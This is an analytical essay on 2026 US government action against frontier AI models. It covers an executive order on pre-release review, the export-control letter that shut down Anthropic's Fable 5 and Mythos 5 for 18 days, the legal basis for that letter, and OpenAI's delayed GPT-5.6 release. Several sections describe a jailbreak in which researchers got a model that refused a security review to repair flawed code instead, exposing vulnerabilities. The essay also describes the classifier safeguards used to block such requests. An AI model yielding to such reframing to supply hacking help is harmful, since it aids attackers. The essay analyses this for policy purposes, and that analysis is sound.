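The Congressional Research Service said a dangerous model could go undetected if its developer declined to take part, the criteria were too narrow, or the review was too short to find the problem. It also warned that collecting sensitive details about models in federal systems would create a target for attackers, and said it was unclear who would pay for some of the work.

Juan Londoño of the libertarian Cato Institute also thought the order was an improvement, but he had roughly the opposite worry. He said in Vigliarolo (2026), *Trump's AI E-(I)-O could let feds pick winners and losers*, that the missing criteria and the government's say over trusted partners could allow "weaponization against companies that have any sort of conflict with the administration". Anthropic was the obvious potential target, since it was still fighting the Pentagon's supply-chain designation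 in court. Senator Mark Warner, a Democrat, said he would watch for attempts to use the testing partnerships to make companies change their products or terms of service.

Both worries can be justified, because the order gives officials no power to stop a dangerous model if its developer refuses to cooperate, yet leaves them plenty of room to burden developers that do cooperate.

The law firms focused mainly on what would happen to a client that refused. Arnold & Porter noted that the order doesn't address this, which leaves agencies free to create incentives. It thought the voluntary standards might later become part of government purchasing rules. Ropes & Gray expected informal pressure on companies that stayed out while their competitors joined. Wilson Sonsini added that the president could still demand information from developers, as Biden had. Such firms earn money by warning clients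 about risks, and in June these were only predictions, because the framework didn't exist yet. By July, Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *License to model* (2026) had a section headed "The not-so 'voluntary' pre-release review".

### What section 3(c) can prevent

Under section 3(c), nothing in "this section" shall be "construed to authorize" a mandatory licensing, preclearance or permitting requirement for new AI models. The Treasury, for example, could not cite section 3 as its authority to require developers to get its permission before releasing a model.

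But an agency that already has a licensing power under a statute can still use it, even though section 3 does not grant a new one. Section 5(a) confirms this by saying that the order does not "impair or otherwise affect" the powers that the law gives to agencies, which include the Commerce Department's control of exports. Linklaters' *New U.S. AI Executive Order Favors Tech Innovation While Prioritizing Security* calls the clause in section 3 a ban on mandatory preclearance, which is stronger than its wording.

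Ten days after the signing, the department restricted two Anthropic models, most likely under export control law (Rozenshtein 2026, *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*). R Street Institute's *The Fable Fiasco* calls this the preclearance regime that the order had disclaimed. That misreads the text, because the disclaimer covers only section 3. It is still a fair complaint about policy, since a reader of section 3(c) would hardly have expected the restrictions.

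Even within section 3, the clause gives developers little protection. It concerns mandatory requirements, so it doesn't stop an official from hinting that declining review might hurt a company's federal contracts. Section 5(c) also rules out suing on the basis of the order, so a developer who sued would have to argue that the agency lacked authority under a statute, and could at most cite section 3(c) as supporting evidence. And the president can amend or revoke an executive order at any time, so section 3(c) could not prevent a later administration from making the review mandatory, which is the change Sacks feared.

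## The shutdown of Fable 5 and Mythos 5

On June 9, 2026, a week after Trump signed the order, Anthropic released two versions of one underlying model. Fable 5, for the general public, had strong safeguards against hacking and dangerous biology. Mythos 5 had fewer, and Anthropic gave it only to a small number of partners in Project Glasswing, its program for cyber defenders. Three days later, the company switched both off because of a government order.

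The main safeguards were classifiers, small AI systems that check each exchange and block it if it looks like hacking. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the company deliberately set them to block many requests that were probably harmless, so that a user who got past them would most likely get something harmless. Anthropic warned at launch that it probably couldn't make any model completely resistant to jailbreaks.

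The government knew about Fable before its release. Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026) cites a source close to the company who said Anthropic had told officials about the release several times and heard no objection. Reuters' *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026) cites another such source, who said the government had tested Fable and approved it. Both sources were speaking for Anthropic's side. The formal review under the June order did not exist yet.

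### From a phone call to a shutdown

Amazon has invested at least $13 billion in Anthropic and supplies much of its computing power. Amazon researchers tested Fable in the first days after launch, found a jailbreak and told Anthropic. On Thursday, June 11, Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned the jailbreak to White House officials on a call about something else, and they urged him to tell Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent. *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026) reports that Jassy did so that day but stressed that he was worried about the hacking abilities of every developer's frontier models. Accounts differ on how the testing began. A source told Politico that the government had asked Amazon for feedback on the model (Nolan, 2026, *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down*).

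Some officials already distrusted Anthropic. Weeks earlier, they had approved the company's list of 111 organizations that would get the earlier Mythos model. Anthropic then told them it had added about 50 more, including a South Korean telecom company that officials suspected of ties to China. Herrera and Nolan cite a *Washington Post* report that the National Security Agency was pushing for emergency export controls even before Fable came out. The jailbreak therefore gave officials a reason to impose controls that at least one agency already wanted.

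At about 1 p.m. on Friday, June 12, officials called Anthropic and gave it 90 minutes to take both models down, a company source told Axios. Anthropic argued that the jailbreak did not justify this. At 5:21 p.m. it received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick requiring a license to provide either model to any "foreign person", wherever that person was. Trump had approved the decision, according to a *Wall Street Journal* report cited in the Washington Examiner's *Amazon researchers used Anthropic AI to find cybersecurity weaknesses*.

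Export law treats giving controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States as an export, called a deemed export. The letter therefore covered a foreign student in California as well as a bank in Paris. Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality in real time, so by about 10 p.m. it had disabled both models for everyone.

Commerce's license requirement was in practice a recall order, and Lutnick apparently intended this. When Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, told him by phone that evening that the company couldn't have the model available under these terms, Lutnick replied, "That's the point." The *Journal* reported the exchange, which the blogger thezvi quotes in *The Once And Future Fable #3*.

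### Two accounts of that Friday

*US government warned Anthropic that Fable 5 had been jailbroken* (Tom's Hardware, 2026) summarizes the administration's version of events, which Sacks posted on X the next day. According to Sacks, a partner that both sides trusted had found a way past the barrier between the consumer model and Mythos's hacking abilities. The administration asked Amodei to fix the jailbreak or withdraw the model, he refused, and officials then "reluctantly" imposed the controls. Sacks argued that a bypass that lets people operate a cyberweapon could hardly be minor. He accused Anthropic of putting its consumer product ahead of safety after it had urged the government to regulate Mythos as a cyberweapon.

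In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5*, published on the Friday night, Anthropic said the jailbreak was narrow, meaning that it got past the safeguards for one kind of request but did not open up the model's full hacking abilities. According to the company, the demonstration it had reviewed turned up a few minor, known flaws that other public models could find without a jailbreak. Anthropic also said that the government had offered only verbal evidence and that Lutnick's letter contained no details of the security concern. It argued that if the government held every developer to this standard, nobody could release a frontier model.

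Neither side disputes that officials asked Anthropic to withdraw the models that Friday, or that it kept them up until the letter came. They disagree about whether the jailbreak justified the demand. Sacks's other option, a fix, was hardly possible in 90 minutes, since Anthropic and the government didn't settle on one until the end of the month. Anthropic complained about missing details, but it had read what it believed was Amazon's report and lacked only the government's reasoning.

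In the same statement, Anthropic said that the government should be able to block unsafe deployments through a statutory process that is "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts", and that this order met none of those conditions. Even thezvi, who thought the government's case was nonsense, believed that, as a matter of political realism, Anthropic should have taken Fable down first and argued afterwards.

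### What outsiders could check

Katie Moussouris, who runs Luta Security and sits on a Commerce Department technical advisory committee, appeared to be the only outside expert who had read Amazon's report, which Anthropic had shown her. She describes the experiment in her firm's *The Fable 5 Export Controls Harm US Cyber Defense*. The researchers took open-source code with known flaws and new code with flaws they had planted, and asked Fable to review it for security problems. Fable refused, but when they asked it to repair the code instead, it did. Turning the output into scripts for testing the repairs took them several manual steps.

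Moussouris considered this ordinary defensive work, not a bypass. But Kahn (2026) points out in *‘Fix this code’* that a model has to find a flaw before it can repair it, so an attacker could use the same method to find flaws in someone else's software.

In a later account, on June 30, Anthropic acknowledged that in one case Fable had also written code showing how to exploit a flaw. But it said that every other model it had tested could produce the same demonstration, including the Chinese model Kimi K2.7 and Anthropic's own, much weaker Claude Haiku 4.5.

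About 100 security professionals signed an open letter asking the government to lift the controls. They wrote that Mythos-class models were good at finding and exploiting flaws but "not uniquely good". Moussouris says her colleagues had not read Amazon's report, so their letter is evidence about what AI models can do in general but does not assess this jailbreak. The letter's argument was also hard to reconcile with how Anthropic had presented Mythos. Semafor's *Anthropic’s conflict with Washington complicates its IPO* warned that the argument risked "ceding the moral high ground". Peter Girnus, a security researcher quoted by Kahn (2026) in *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models*, said that if a company keeps describing its product as a munition, "eventually a government takes you at your word".

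The government's evidence is harder to assess. eWeek's *Anthropic vs Washington* reports that the White House had the NSA check Amazon's findings, and that the agency concluded Fable's safeguards could be stripped away. Anthropic says CAISI later tested both the old and the new safeguards and agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong". These conclusions may be compatible, but outsiders can't tell without seeing the tests.

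Semafor also reported that people in the White House suspected a group linked to China had gained access to Mythos. Anthropic said officials never raised this in their conversations about the jailbreak. According to thezvi, *The Verge* traced the story to a brief incident some weeks earlier. In his letter, Lutnick cited the risk that military intelligence users in China, Russia or similar countries might deploy the models, a risk that could exist even if no one had done so.

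The public evidence favors Anthropic's account of what Amazon demonstrated. It is less clear whether the same method could have drawn more dangerous abilities out of Fable. A defender of the order might argue that getting past Fable's safeguards is a problem even if what came out was minor. thezvi considers this argument and proposes an experiment to settle it. The experiment would use real software with an unpatched flaw that Mythos can exploit but weaker models can't, and test whether someone using Fable with this method does better than someone using the weaker models. Anthropic says the method exposed no ability unique to Mythos, but it is relying on its own tests.

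### Who lost access

Anthropic said it had deployed Fable to hundreds of millions of people. These people could still use Anthropic's older models, but businesses that had built Fable into their software had to act quickly. The law firm Greenberg Traurig advised such companies to disable or reroute their connections to the two models, and to record when access stopped and which model they used instead.

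Glasswing partners also lost Mythos 5, although the complaint was about Fable's safeguards. Camille Stewart Gloster, a former White House cyber official, said many companies had been using Mythos to look for flaws in their own systems. She thought the halt would leave them less time before attackers caught up.

The British member of Parliament Al Carns said hospitals, companies and researchers had been using Fable. Prime Minister Keir Starmer reportedly asked for an exemption for British people and companies, and the administration refused. The order also shut out the UK's AI Security Institute, which had helped Anthropic test Fable's safeguards before launch. Politicians in France and Britain cited the episode as a reason to build AI that Washington can't switch off. Alex Stamos, the security executive who organized the open letter, said companies were already signing backup contracts with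 suppliers outside the United States.

The order also covered Anthropic's own foreign employees, many of whom needed the models for their work. The company had filed confidentially that month to go public, after investors valued it at $965 billion. It warned investors in its prospectus that the government might take similar action again, as Reuters' *Anthropic warns govt actions could hurt revenue, customer relationships* (2026) reported in October.

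### How the controls came off

Anthropic sent senior technical staff to Washington that weekend, but by Tuesday, June 16, the talks had reached an impasse. Officials were reportedly insisting on safeguards that nobody could bypass, which no developer knows how to build. A source familiar with the administration's thinking suggested to Axios that an "attitude fix" might be enough instead, after which "everyone feels safe, secure and happy" (quoted in Willison, 2026). The FDA would probably not cite a company's attitude in a letter of deficiencies.

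On June 26 Lutnick sent a second letter. It exempted certain trusted partners, their foreign employees, and Anthropic's foreign employees from the license requirement for Mythos 5, according to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). The exemption did not cover Fable 5, so on paper Anthropic's foreign employees could work with Mythos 5, which had fewer safeguards, but not with Fable 5. The next day Axios reported that other agencies had cleared Fable 5 but that the Pentagon and the NSA still had to agree.

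Commerce lifted the controls on both models on June 30, and Anthropic restored public access to Fable on July 1. This explains why some sources say the outage lasted 18 days and others say 19. The controls were in force for 18 days, and Fable returned on the 19th day after Anthropic switched it off. (Rasser (2026), in *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down*, dates the return of public access to June 30, which is a day early.)

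Anthropic trained a new classifier that blocks Amazon's method more than 99% of the time. Moussouris had predicted that any fix would make the model worse for defenders, and Anthropic concedes that the classifier flags harmless requests more often during routine coding and debugging. It is unclear how much protection the classifier adds, because blocked requests go to Claude Opus 4.8, which can find the same flaws according to Anthropic's own tests.

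Anthropic also promised the government that it would provide earlier access to major new models and their safeguards, report serious jailbreaks quickly, share its reports on attackers before publishing them, and supply staff and computing power for joint research. Anthropic, Amazon, Microsoft and Google began drafting a scale for the severity of jailbreaks. The scale would measure how far a jailbreak takes an attacker beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it allows, how much work an attack would still need, and how easily someone could find the technique. If officials and the company had agreed on such a scale before June 12, they would have been judging severity by the same criteria.

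### Questions from Congress

House Democrats Sam Liccardo and Ted Lieu and House Republicans Jay Obernolte and Scott Franklin wrote to Lutnick while the models were still offline. Their June 18 letter, published as Office of Rep. Sam Liccardo's *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (2026), asks 12 questions and requests answers by June 26. The questions include what evidence the department had, whether it had tested other developers' models against the same standard, what Anthropic would have to do to get the controls lifted, and who would decide. Under drug law, a company can look up the answers to most such questions before it applies for approval.

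Some Republicans partly supported the order. Andrew Garbarino, who chairs the House Homeland Security Committee, said in CyberScoop's *Lawmakers leery about Trump administration’s Anthropic order* (2026) that the administration was right to treat AI hacking as a national security issue, but that its response should not disadvantage American companies and defenders. Senator Mark Warner, a Democrat, accepted that some models might warrant export restrictions, but he wanted Congress to write the rules and questioned whether hostility to Anthropic had driven this decision. Anthropic had been in a dispute with the Pentagon since the winter, but Sacks denied that it was connected to the order.

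Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the Commerce bureau responsible for export controls, told a House hearing in July that the decision "wasn't based on a phone call" (S&P Global, 2026). He said it rested on the government's own evaluation of the risks, and that CAISI, not his bureau, was responsible for such evaluations. The State, Defense and Energy departments formally review export license applications, but they had not formally reviewed the letter, and Kessler said the law didn't require them to.

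Representative Ami Bera asked Kessler whether the government could compel the next developer to come forward voluntarily. Kessler replied that companies now knew his bureau had "tools at our disposal to limit the dissemination of the models" if they did not follow the process in the June order. After that answer, a developer that declined the review would have to consider that it might receive a letter like the one Anthropic received.

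## The legal authority for restricting a model

No federal statute requires a developer to get permission before it releases an AI model. The tools Kessler said his bureau had are powers that Congress granted for other purposes, mainly the power to control exports. Before June 12, 2026, the Commerce Department had never used that power to restrict access to an AI model, and no court has ruled on whether it may.

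### How export control works

The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 (ECRA) lets the president control exports of goods, software and technology. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) administers these controls through the Export Administration Regulations (EAR), which also cover shipments between foreign countries and transfers within a foreign country. According to BIS's *Scope of the Export Administration Regulations*, the rules apply to almost everything in the United States and almost every American-made item abroad. This coverage gives BIS jurisdiction over an item, but most items can leave the country without a license.

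Whether a shipment needs a license depends on the item, the destination, the recipient and the use. BIS publishes a Commerce Control List of sensitive items, each with a classification number. Other rules restrict shipments to dangerous recipients, even of items that aren't on the list. An American company can ship an office chair to Norway without a license, but it would need one to ship the same chair to Russian military intelligence.

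BIS can send a company an "is informed" letter saying that it now needs a license for certain transactions. The requirement applies immediately, without public comment. According to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”*, Commerce has sent such letters fairly regularly to companies that export chips and chipmaking equipment to China. Those letters usually concern particular buyers, and a public rule often follows. Each letter binds only the company that receives it, so competitors can keep selling similar products.

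A willful violation of export law can bring up to 20 years in prison, a much heavier penalty than the one for selling an unapproved drug. Lutnick threatened Anthropic with criminal and civil penalties in his letter, according to News Times' *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026).

### The two provisions in the letter

HEAL Security's *U.S. Commerce Dept Imposes Export Controls on Anthropic’s Claude Mythos 5* reports that the letter required Anthropic to get a license to take either model out of the United States "in any manner", move it between or within foreign countries, or release it to a foreign person in the United States. The requirement would last until the Bureau of Industry and Security sent another letter. Lutnick based the requirement on one provision of the Export Control Reform Act and one of the Export Administration Regulations.

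The ECRA provision, section 4817 of title 50 of the U.S. Code, concerns "emerging and foundational technologies". The president leads a process in which several departments identify technologies essential to national security, with a required public comment period. The commerce secretary then controls exports of the technology "identified pursuant to" that process, and may use interim controls, such as a letter informing a company that it needs a license. On a natural reading, officials must identify the technology before they send the letter. The four House members who wrote to Lutnick in June asked whether the department had followed this process for Anthropic's models and, if not, on what basis it had bypassed it.

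The EAR provision, section 744.22, fits even less well. It concerns military intelligence in ten countries, including China, Russia, Iran and North Korea. BIS may tell a company that it needs a license for "specific exports" because of an "unacceptable risk" that they will reach a military-intelligence end user or end use. The end users are intelligence or reconnaissance organizations of the armed forces, such as Russia's GRU. The end uses are work on certain weapons and military equipment in support of such organizations.

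A bank in Paris is neither, so the government has to rely on the risk of diversion. Anyone with an account can share the password or the model's answers, and a GRU officer would be unlikely to disclose that affiliation when signing up. Commerce seems to have reasoned this way, since it wrote in its June 26 letter that it had evaluated "diversion risks", according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). Mayer Brown accepts that the models' reported hacking abilities give the finding some factual basis, but calls it unprecedented to require licenses on these grounds for every foreign person, regardless of country or use. If the possibility that someone might pass an item on is enough to require a license, the list of countries no longer limits the rule.

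Section 744.22 also doesn't say how to decide whether a risk is unacceptable. *Did the US Government Just Set An AI Export Precedent* (Hoefer, 2026), written by a Washington lobbyist, describes two approaches. Officials could ask how much a model adds to what adversaries can already do. Under that approach, it matters a great deal whether weaker models could reproduce Amazon's demonstration, as Anthropic says they could. Or officials could restrict any model with a dangerous ability, because nobody can take an ability back once it has spread. The second approach is easier to administer, since officials needn't know what every other model can do, but it would cover nearly every frontier model.

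Anthropic could have applied for licenses instead of switching the models off. But under section 744.22, BIS reviews applications with a presumption of denial.

### What Anthropic was exporting

Both provisions apply only to exports and similar transfers, so the government also has to identify what Anthropic was transferring. The possibilities are the weights, the model's answers and use of the model over the internet.

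Rozenshtein considers the weights the clearest fit for export controls, because they are the technology itself. Sending them to Paris would plainly be an export. Giving a foreign engineer in San Francisco access to them would probably be a deemed export, and Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* agrees. In January 2025 the Biden administration put the weights of some closed models on the control list. In May 2025 Trump's Commerce Department said it would rescind the rule, and it has not enforced it. Customers of a hosted model never receive the weights, so a control on the weights alone would have left Fable running for the public. It would also have locked out Anthropic's foreign researchers, including some who were needed to fix the jailbreak.

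Rozenshtein suggested that a model's answers could count as exports, which avoids the problem that users never receive the model. This theory depends on how the EAR defines technology, which is roughly information needed to develop, produce or use another item the rules cover. If Fable told a user in Paris how to build a controlled hacking tool, that explanation might be technology, and Anthropic would clearly have sent it abroad.

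But it covers only dangerous answers. To justify a ban on all answers, the government would have to show that Anthropic's safeguards couldn't stop the dangerous ones, which the two sides disputed. Lutnick's letter also restricted the models themselves and named no controlled item that they would help someone make. The EAR doesn't cover published information, so a description of a published flaw is not controlled, even if it comes from Fable.

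It is also unclear who the exporter would be. In 2009 BIS advised that a company renting out computing power is not the exporter of what its customers produce with it, according to Latham & Watkins' *What the Remote Access Security Act Means for Export Controls Compliance Programs* (2026). Anthropic supplies far more than computing power, so it could not safely rely on that opinion.

### Is using a model an export?

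A ban as broad as the one Anthropic carried out can be justified only under the third theory, that letting a foreigner use a hosted model is itself an export. The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a think tank, points out in *Remote Access Security Act (RASA)* that the June 12 letter referred to taking the model out of the country and may not have covered use over the internet. That reading is hard to accept given the June 26 letter, which Reddie (2026) quotes in *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain*. In it, Lutnick permitted trusted partners "to access" Mythos 5 by lifting the license requirement for exports to them, so the department evidently thought that access required a license.

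The regulations give this theory little support. Under BIS's definition of a release, a foreign person must either inspect an item in a way that reveals technology or source code, or receive either in a spoken or written exchange. Someone chatting with Fable sees neither its weights nor its code. BIS said in 2016 that theoretical or potential access is not a release. In a 2014 opinion, it had advised that customers who use software in the cloud without downloading it do not receive an export of that software. Latham & Watkins says this opinion allowed the online software industry to grow without treating every customer interaction as a possible export. The opinion concerned one set of facts and was not meant as a general rule, but it was still on BIS's website at the end of June 2026.

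The government's best argument rests on distillation, in which someone sends a model a huge number of questions and uses the answers to train another model. This can transfer some of the first model's ability abroad without moving its weights. Anthropic has itself accused foreign developers, including China's DeepSeek, of extracting abilities from its models this way.

The Harvard essay argues that the chance of distillation shouldn't make access to a model a deemed export. It compares distillation to reconstructing a program's human-readable source code from its object code, the form a computer runs. Engineers can sometimes do this, with difficulty, yet BIS's definition of an export excludes giving object code to a foreign person in the United States.

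This argument works well for a foreign student in California but less well for the bank in Paris, because the exclusion applies only inside the United States and sending object code abroad can still be an export. The 2014 opinion is the better defense for users abroad. Distillation takes a great many queries, so the risk of it would justify limits on heavy or suspicious use more easily than a ban on all foreign users.

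The essay also suggests that Anthropic might have used the exception for published software, which covers software available to the public "without restrictions upon its further dissemination". Fable fits this poorly because the public could buy access to the model but couldn't copy it and pass it on. Mythos 5 doesn't fit at all, since only selected partners could use it. Open-weight models fit much better, so a developer can take a model largely outside these rules by publishing its weights, the only irreversible form of release.

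Three days after the letter, Rozenshtein called its legal framework "facially plausible", while the Harvard essay calls the legal backing "novel and uncertain". Their views are closer than those phrases suggest, because Rozenshtein also thought it "far from clear" that remote use of a model is an export. He found it plausible that export law covers the weights and perhaps some answers. Loveless, in *Two Export-Control Readings of the Fable 5 Suspension*, puts the government's case in similarly general terms: export controls have always covered intangible technology, and a frontier model has the mix of civilian and military uses that they exist to govern. This is a good reason to count a model as a controlled item, but it doesn't show that Anthropic exports the model whenever a foreigner uses it.

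### The Remote Access Security Act

Five months before the letter, the House of Representatives voted 369 to 22 for the Remote Access Security Act, which would give Commerce power over remote access. The bill is mainly meant to stop Chinese companies from renting over the internet the advanced chips they are not allowed to buy. Its sponsor, Mike Lawler, told the House that under existing law, "physical export controls do not apply to remote access of items", according to the Congressional Record's *Remote Access Security Act* (2026).

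Anyone challenging the letter could quote Lawler against the department. His remark isn't conclusive, because Congress sometimes passes laws just to remove doubt. Gabe Amo, who spoke for the Democrats, said only that current law did not "explicitly" cover remote access.

The House text would supply most of the authority that was missing in June. It covers any foreign person's access over a network to any item under ECRA, if the secretary finds that the item's use could pose a serious risk to national security or foreign policy. IAPS thinks this would include hosted AI models.

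The Senate version would not, because it is limited to rented computing infrastructure, items on the control list, and users tied to China, Russia, Iran or North Korea. One House cosponsor described the bill to his colleagues as if it contained such a list of countries, but the text they were considering did not. The Senate had still not voted on July 30, and the bill might become part of the annual defense bill, according to Freshfields' *Remote Access or Remote Possibility?* (2026).

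### Emergency powers and other statutes

The government might have more success with the International Emergency Economic Powers Act (IEEPA) of 1977, the basis of most American sanctions. Once the president has declared an emergency over a foreign threat, the act allows him to block or regulate many dealings in which foreigners have an interest. Those dealings can include services, so in one respect the act is better suited than export law to restricting a hosted model. The Treasury's sanctions on Russia already restrict some cloud services.

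The president can't use the International Emergency Economic Powers Act (IEEPA) to regulate "information or informational materials". The ACLU's *Amended Complaint* (2025) relied on this exemption in a challenge to sanctions on the International Criminal Court. It is unclear whether the exemption covers AI models, because Treasury's sanctions rules exempt only material that already exists, and a model writes its answers on request.

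The Harvard essay says that the export regulations have no such limit, but it doesn't account for part of the statute that Lutnick cited. Section 4817(b)(4) forbids the secretary to use that provision to control any technology described in IEEPA's list of exemptions. When the department relied on section 4817, it therefore became bound by the exemption for informational materials. Section 744.22 doesn't contain that exemption, which gives the government a reason to prefer it even though it fits a worldwide ban badly.

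The rules on foreign technology in American supply chains provide no better authority for restricting a model. Executive Order 13873 of 2019 is aimed at foreign adversaries who might exploit weaknesses in American communications systems. It deals mainly with imported technology, but Anthropic was exporting its own. The Pentagon used a different supply-chain law against Anthropic earlier in the year. According to an analysis in Lawfare, Congress wrote that law to counter foreign adversaries and limited it to what the military and its contractors buy for military systems.

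The Defense Production Act, which Biden used to make developers report their safety tests, lets the president demand information from companies, require them to fill government orders first, and allocate materials and services for national defense. A president could use it to learn about a model and perhaps to get early access for the military. But the act doesn't require companies to get permission to sell a product. The allocation power is mainly for directing scarce supplies to military needs, so it would be an odd basis for withholding a model that can serve millions of people at once.

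### The tariff decision and major questions

A court might also apply the major questions doctrine, which the Supreme Court set out by name in a 2022 case about power plant emissions. When an agency claims a power of great economic and political significance, judges look for clear authorization from Congress. They are especially skeptical when the agency bases the claim on a law it had long read more narrowly.

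On February 20, 2026, the Supreme Court held in *Learning Resources v. Trump* that the International Emergency Economic Powers Act (IEEPA) does not authorize tariffs, according to Cleary Trade Watch's *Supreme Court Strikes Down IEEPA Tariffs* (2026). The statute allows the president to "regulate" imports, but the majority held that this word does not include a power to tax. Only three of the six justices in the majority relied on the major questions doctrine, while the other three thought an ordinary reading of the statute was enough.

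The decision shows that the Court will read a national security statute narrowly even when the president has declared an emergency. Still, the government has a stronger case for restricting models than it had for tariffs. ECRA plainly grants power over exports, so the dispute would be over how broadly to define "exports". A letter to one company also seems minor compared with tariffs on most of the world.

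The theory behind the letter reaches much further, however. Mayer Brown notes that if remote access to technology counts as an export, BIS could regulate a wide range of cloud services that export law has never covered. That breadth, together with BIS's own earlier opinions and the House bill, gives a challenger a respectable argument that Congress has not clearly granted BIS this power.

### Why few export decisions reach a judge

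Under the Administrative Procedure Act, people can usually ask a court to strike down an agency's decision as arbitrary or badly explained. Section 4821 of title 50 of the U.S. Code exempts nearly everything officials do under the Export Control Reform Act (ECRA) from that review, and from the usual requirement to invite public comment on new rules. In 1991 the Administrative Conference of the United States, a federal body that studies agency procedure, called an earlier version of this exemption unnecessary and urged Congress to repeal it (ACUS). Congress included the exemption when it passed ECRA in 2018.

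A company can still argue that an order violates the Constitution or that an official acted wholly outside the statute. The second argument is called an *ultra vires* claim. The Supreme Court compared one to a Hail Mary pass in 2025, and such claims rarely succeed.

Anthropic could therefore have argued in court that Lutnick had no power over access to a hosted model. It would have had much more trouble arguing that he had misjudged the jailbreak, relied on weak evidence or failed to give reasons. A drug company can raise those complaints in a federal appeals court when the FDA rejects its application, and they were Anthropic's main complaints in June.

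### Legion LegalTech v. United States

Legion, an American startup that makes software for litigators and is an Anthropic customer, sued Lutnick and others in federal court in Washington on June 23. Some of its programmers are Canadians working in Canada, so the letter applied to them directly. Legion called the harm "immediate, irreparable and existential", according to Business Standard. Anthropic, which was still negotiating, said it was "grateful to the administration" for trying to resolve the matter quickly.

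Legion asked the court to vacate the order and signaled that it would seek an injunction, according to The Next Web (2026). It argued that the order went beyond ECRA and IEEPA (MLex, *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US to undo Fable 5, Mythos 5*, 2026) and that the models were informational materials. TechRadar's *'Way out of line'* reports that Legion also argued that no export classification covered access to a cloud-hosted model. Legion also said that Anthropic had obeyed the government only under threat of enforcement. A customer needs to establish this because the government could otherwise blame the supplier for the harm.

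The argument about classifications is weaker than it sounds, because Section 744.22 applies to any item subject to the EAR, including items with no entry on the control list. The department therefore didn't need a classification for Fable. It did need an export, so Legion's claim that ECRA does not cover hosted access was much stronger.

Legion dropped its claims after Commerce lifted the controls, Sawicki (2026) reported on July 7, so no judge ruled on the department's legal theory. The department remained free to use the same theory against another developer, which Legion's chief executive, Arthur Rothrock, had said he was suing to prevent.

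Commerce could make the next case more orderly by publishing a rule. Mayer Brown suggests a temporary category on the control list, the kind BIS uses for items it hasn't yet permanently classified. Such a rule could state which technical features bring a model under control, so developers would know before release whether their model was covered. Kessler told the House in July that he expected the government to develop more rules on frontier models, but he also said he did not think more regulation "equates to more national security" (S&P Global).

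### What the president can do without Congress

The president needs no new law to ask a developer for early access to a model. Agencies also need no new law to sign testing agreements like CAISI's or to make testing a condition of buying a model, because a developer can decline the agreement or the sale.

Export law gives the government some power to compel developers. The Commerce Department can probably require a license before a developer sends a frontier model's weights abroad or gives them to a foreign engineer in the United States. It can restrict deliveries to the GRU, Russia's military intelligence agency, and similar organizations. It may also be able to restrict some model answers that explain how to make controlled items. It is unclear whether it can restrict ordinary foreign use of a hosted model.

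None of these powers lets officials bar a developer from offering a model to Americans. The June letter had that effect only because Anthropic couldn't tell which users were foreign. A developer that checked citizenship and residence at sign-up could comply with the same letter by cutting off foreigners, including its own foreign staff, and keep serving everyone else. Officials could only request that it withdraw the model from the American market too.

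## The delayed release of GPT-5.6 and the classified framework

Two weeks after Lutnick's letter to Anthropic, OpenAI delayed the full release of GPT-5.6 because officials asked it to. The company announced GPT-5.6 on June 26, 2026, as a family of three models called Sol, Terra and Luna, in descending order of ability and price. According to OpenAI's *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026), it had shown the government the models' abilities and its release plans before the launch, and the government asked it to offer the models only to a small group of trusted partners at first. OpenAI expected to release them to everyone within weeks.

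### Thirteen days in preview

*GPT-5.6 Lands in Limbo* describes the group as around 20 organizations approved by the government. OpenAI said only that it had told the government who was taking part, which does not mean officials could veto participants. The company did not disclose the organizations' names.

Sol's hacking ability was an obvious reason for the government to take an interest. On ExploitBench, a test of how well models exploit software flaws, Sol roughly matched Mythos Preview while producing about a third as much text. But OpenAI said Sol stayed below "Critical", the top risk level in the company's safety framework. In tests on the Chromium and Firefox browsers, Sol found bugs and some building blocks of an attack, but did not assemble a complete working attack on its own.

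It is harder to see why the request covered Terra, which OpenAI described as about as capable as GPT-5.5, a model it had already released. (Terra may have been a better hacker than that suggests. OpenAI reported that all three models improved strongly on another hacking benchmark when it let them reason for longer.)

CAISI ran the review, according to Stan (2026), in *OpenAI releases GPT-5.6 after US government approval*. Lutnick, Bessent and Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director, also took part. OpenAI sent technical staff to Washington to answer CAISI's questions, and Altman said the company made "many changes" during the talks. Those changes could have ranged from fixing a serious flaw that CAISI found to adjusting the filters. OpenAI released the models to the public on July 9, thirteen days after the preview began.

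This differed from the procedure in the June order, which gave CAISI no role and set a 30-day period that ends before trusted partners get a model. Here, all 13 days fell between the release to partners and the public release. Officials had also seen something of the models before June 26, so they were involved for more than 13 days, though it is not known how much longer.

OpenAI said it complied because doing so was "the strongest path to broader availability in the coming weeks". It did not want such a process to become "the long-term default", because that would keep the best tools from developers, businesses and the people who defend computer systems. It hoped to work out a repeatable process with the administration instead.

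### Dean Ball's argument

Dean Ball, who contributed to the Trump administration's AI Action Plan while on the White House staff, thought he had seen this coming. When Trump signed the order, Ball argued that its voluntary testing program was really an involuntary licensing regime. In Hyperdimensional's *What Should Be Done*, an essay he published in late June, he wrote that the treatment of Fable and GPT-5.6 had proved him right. (A note at the top says that nothing in the essay is an official or unofficial view of OpenAI, so he presumably has some connection with the company.)

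Ball's main complaint was that nobody, including the administration, knew what a developer had to do to get the license. Officials had no standard that would make them comfortable with the public release of a model as capable as Mythos, so he expected them to refuse every developer that asked until somebody wrote one.

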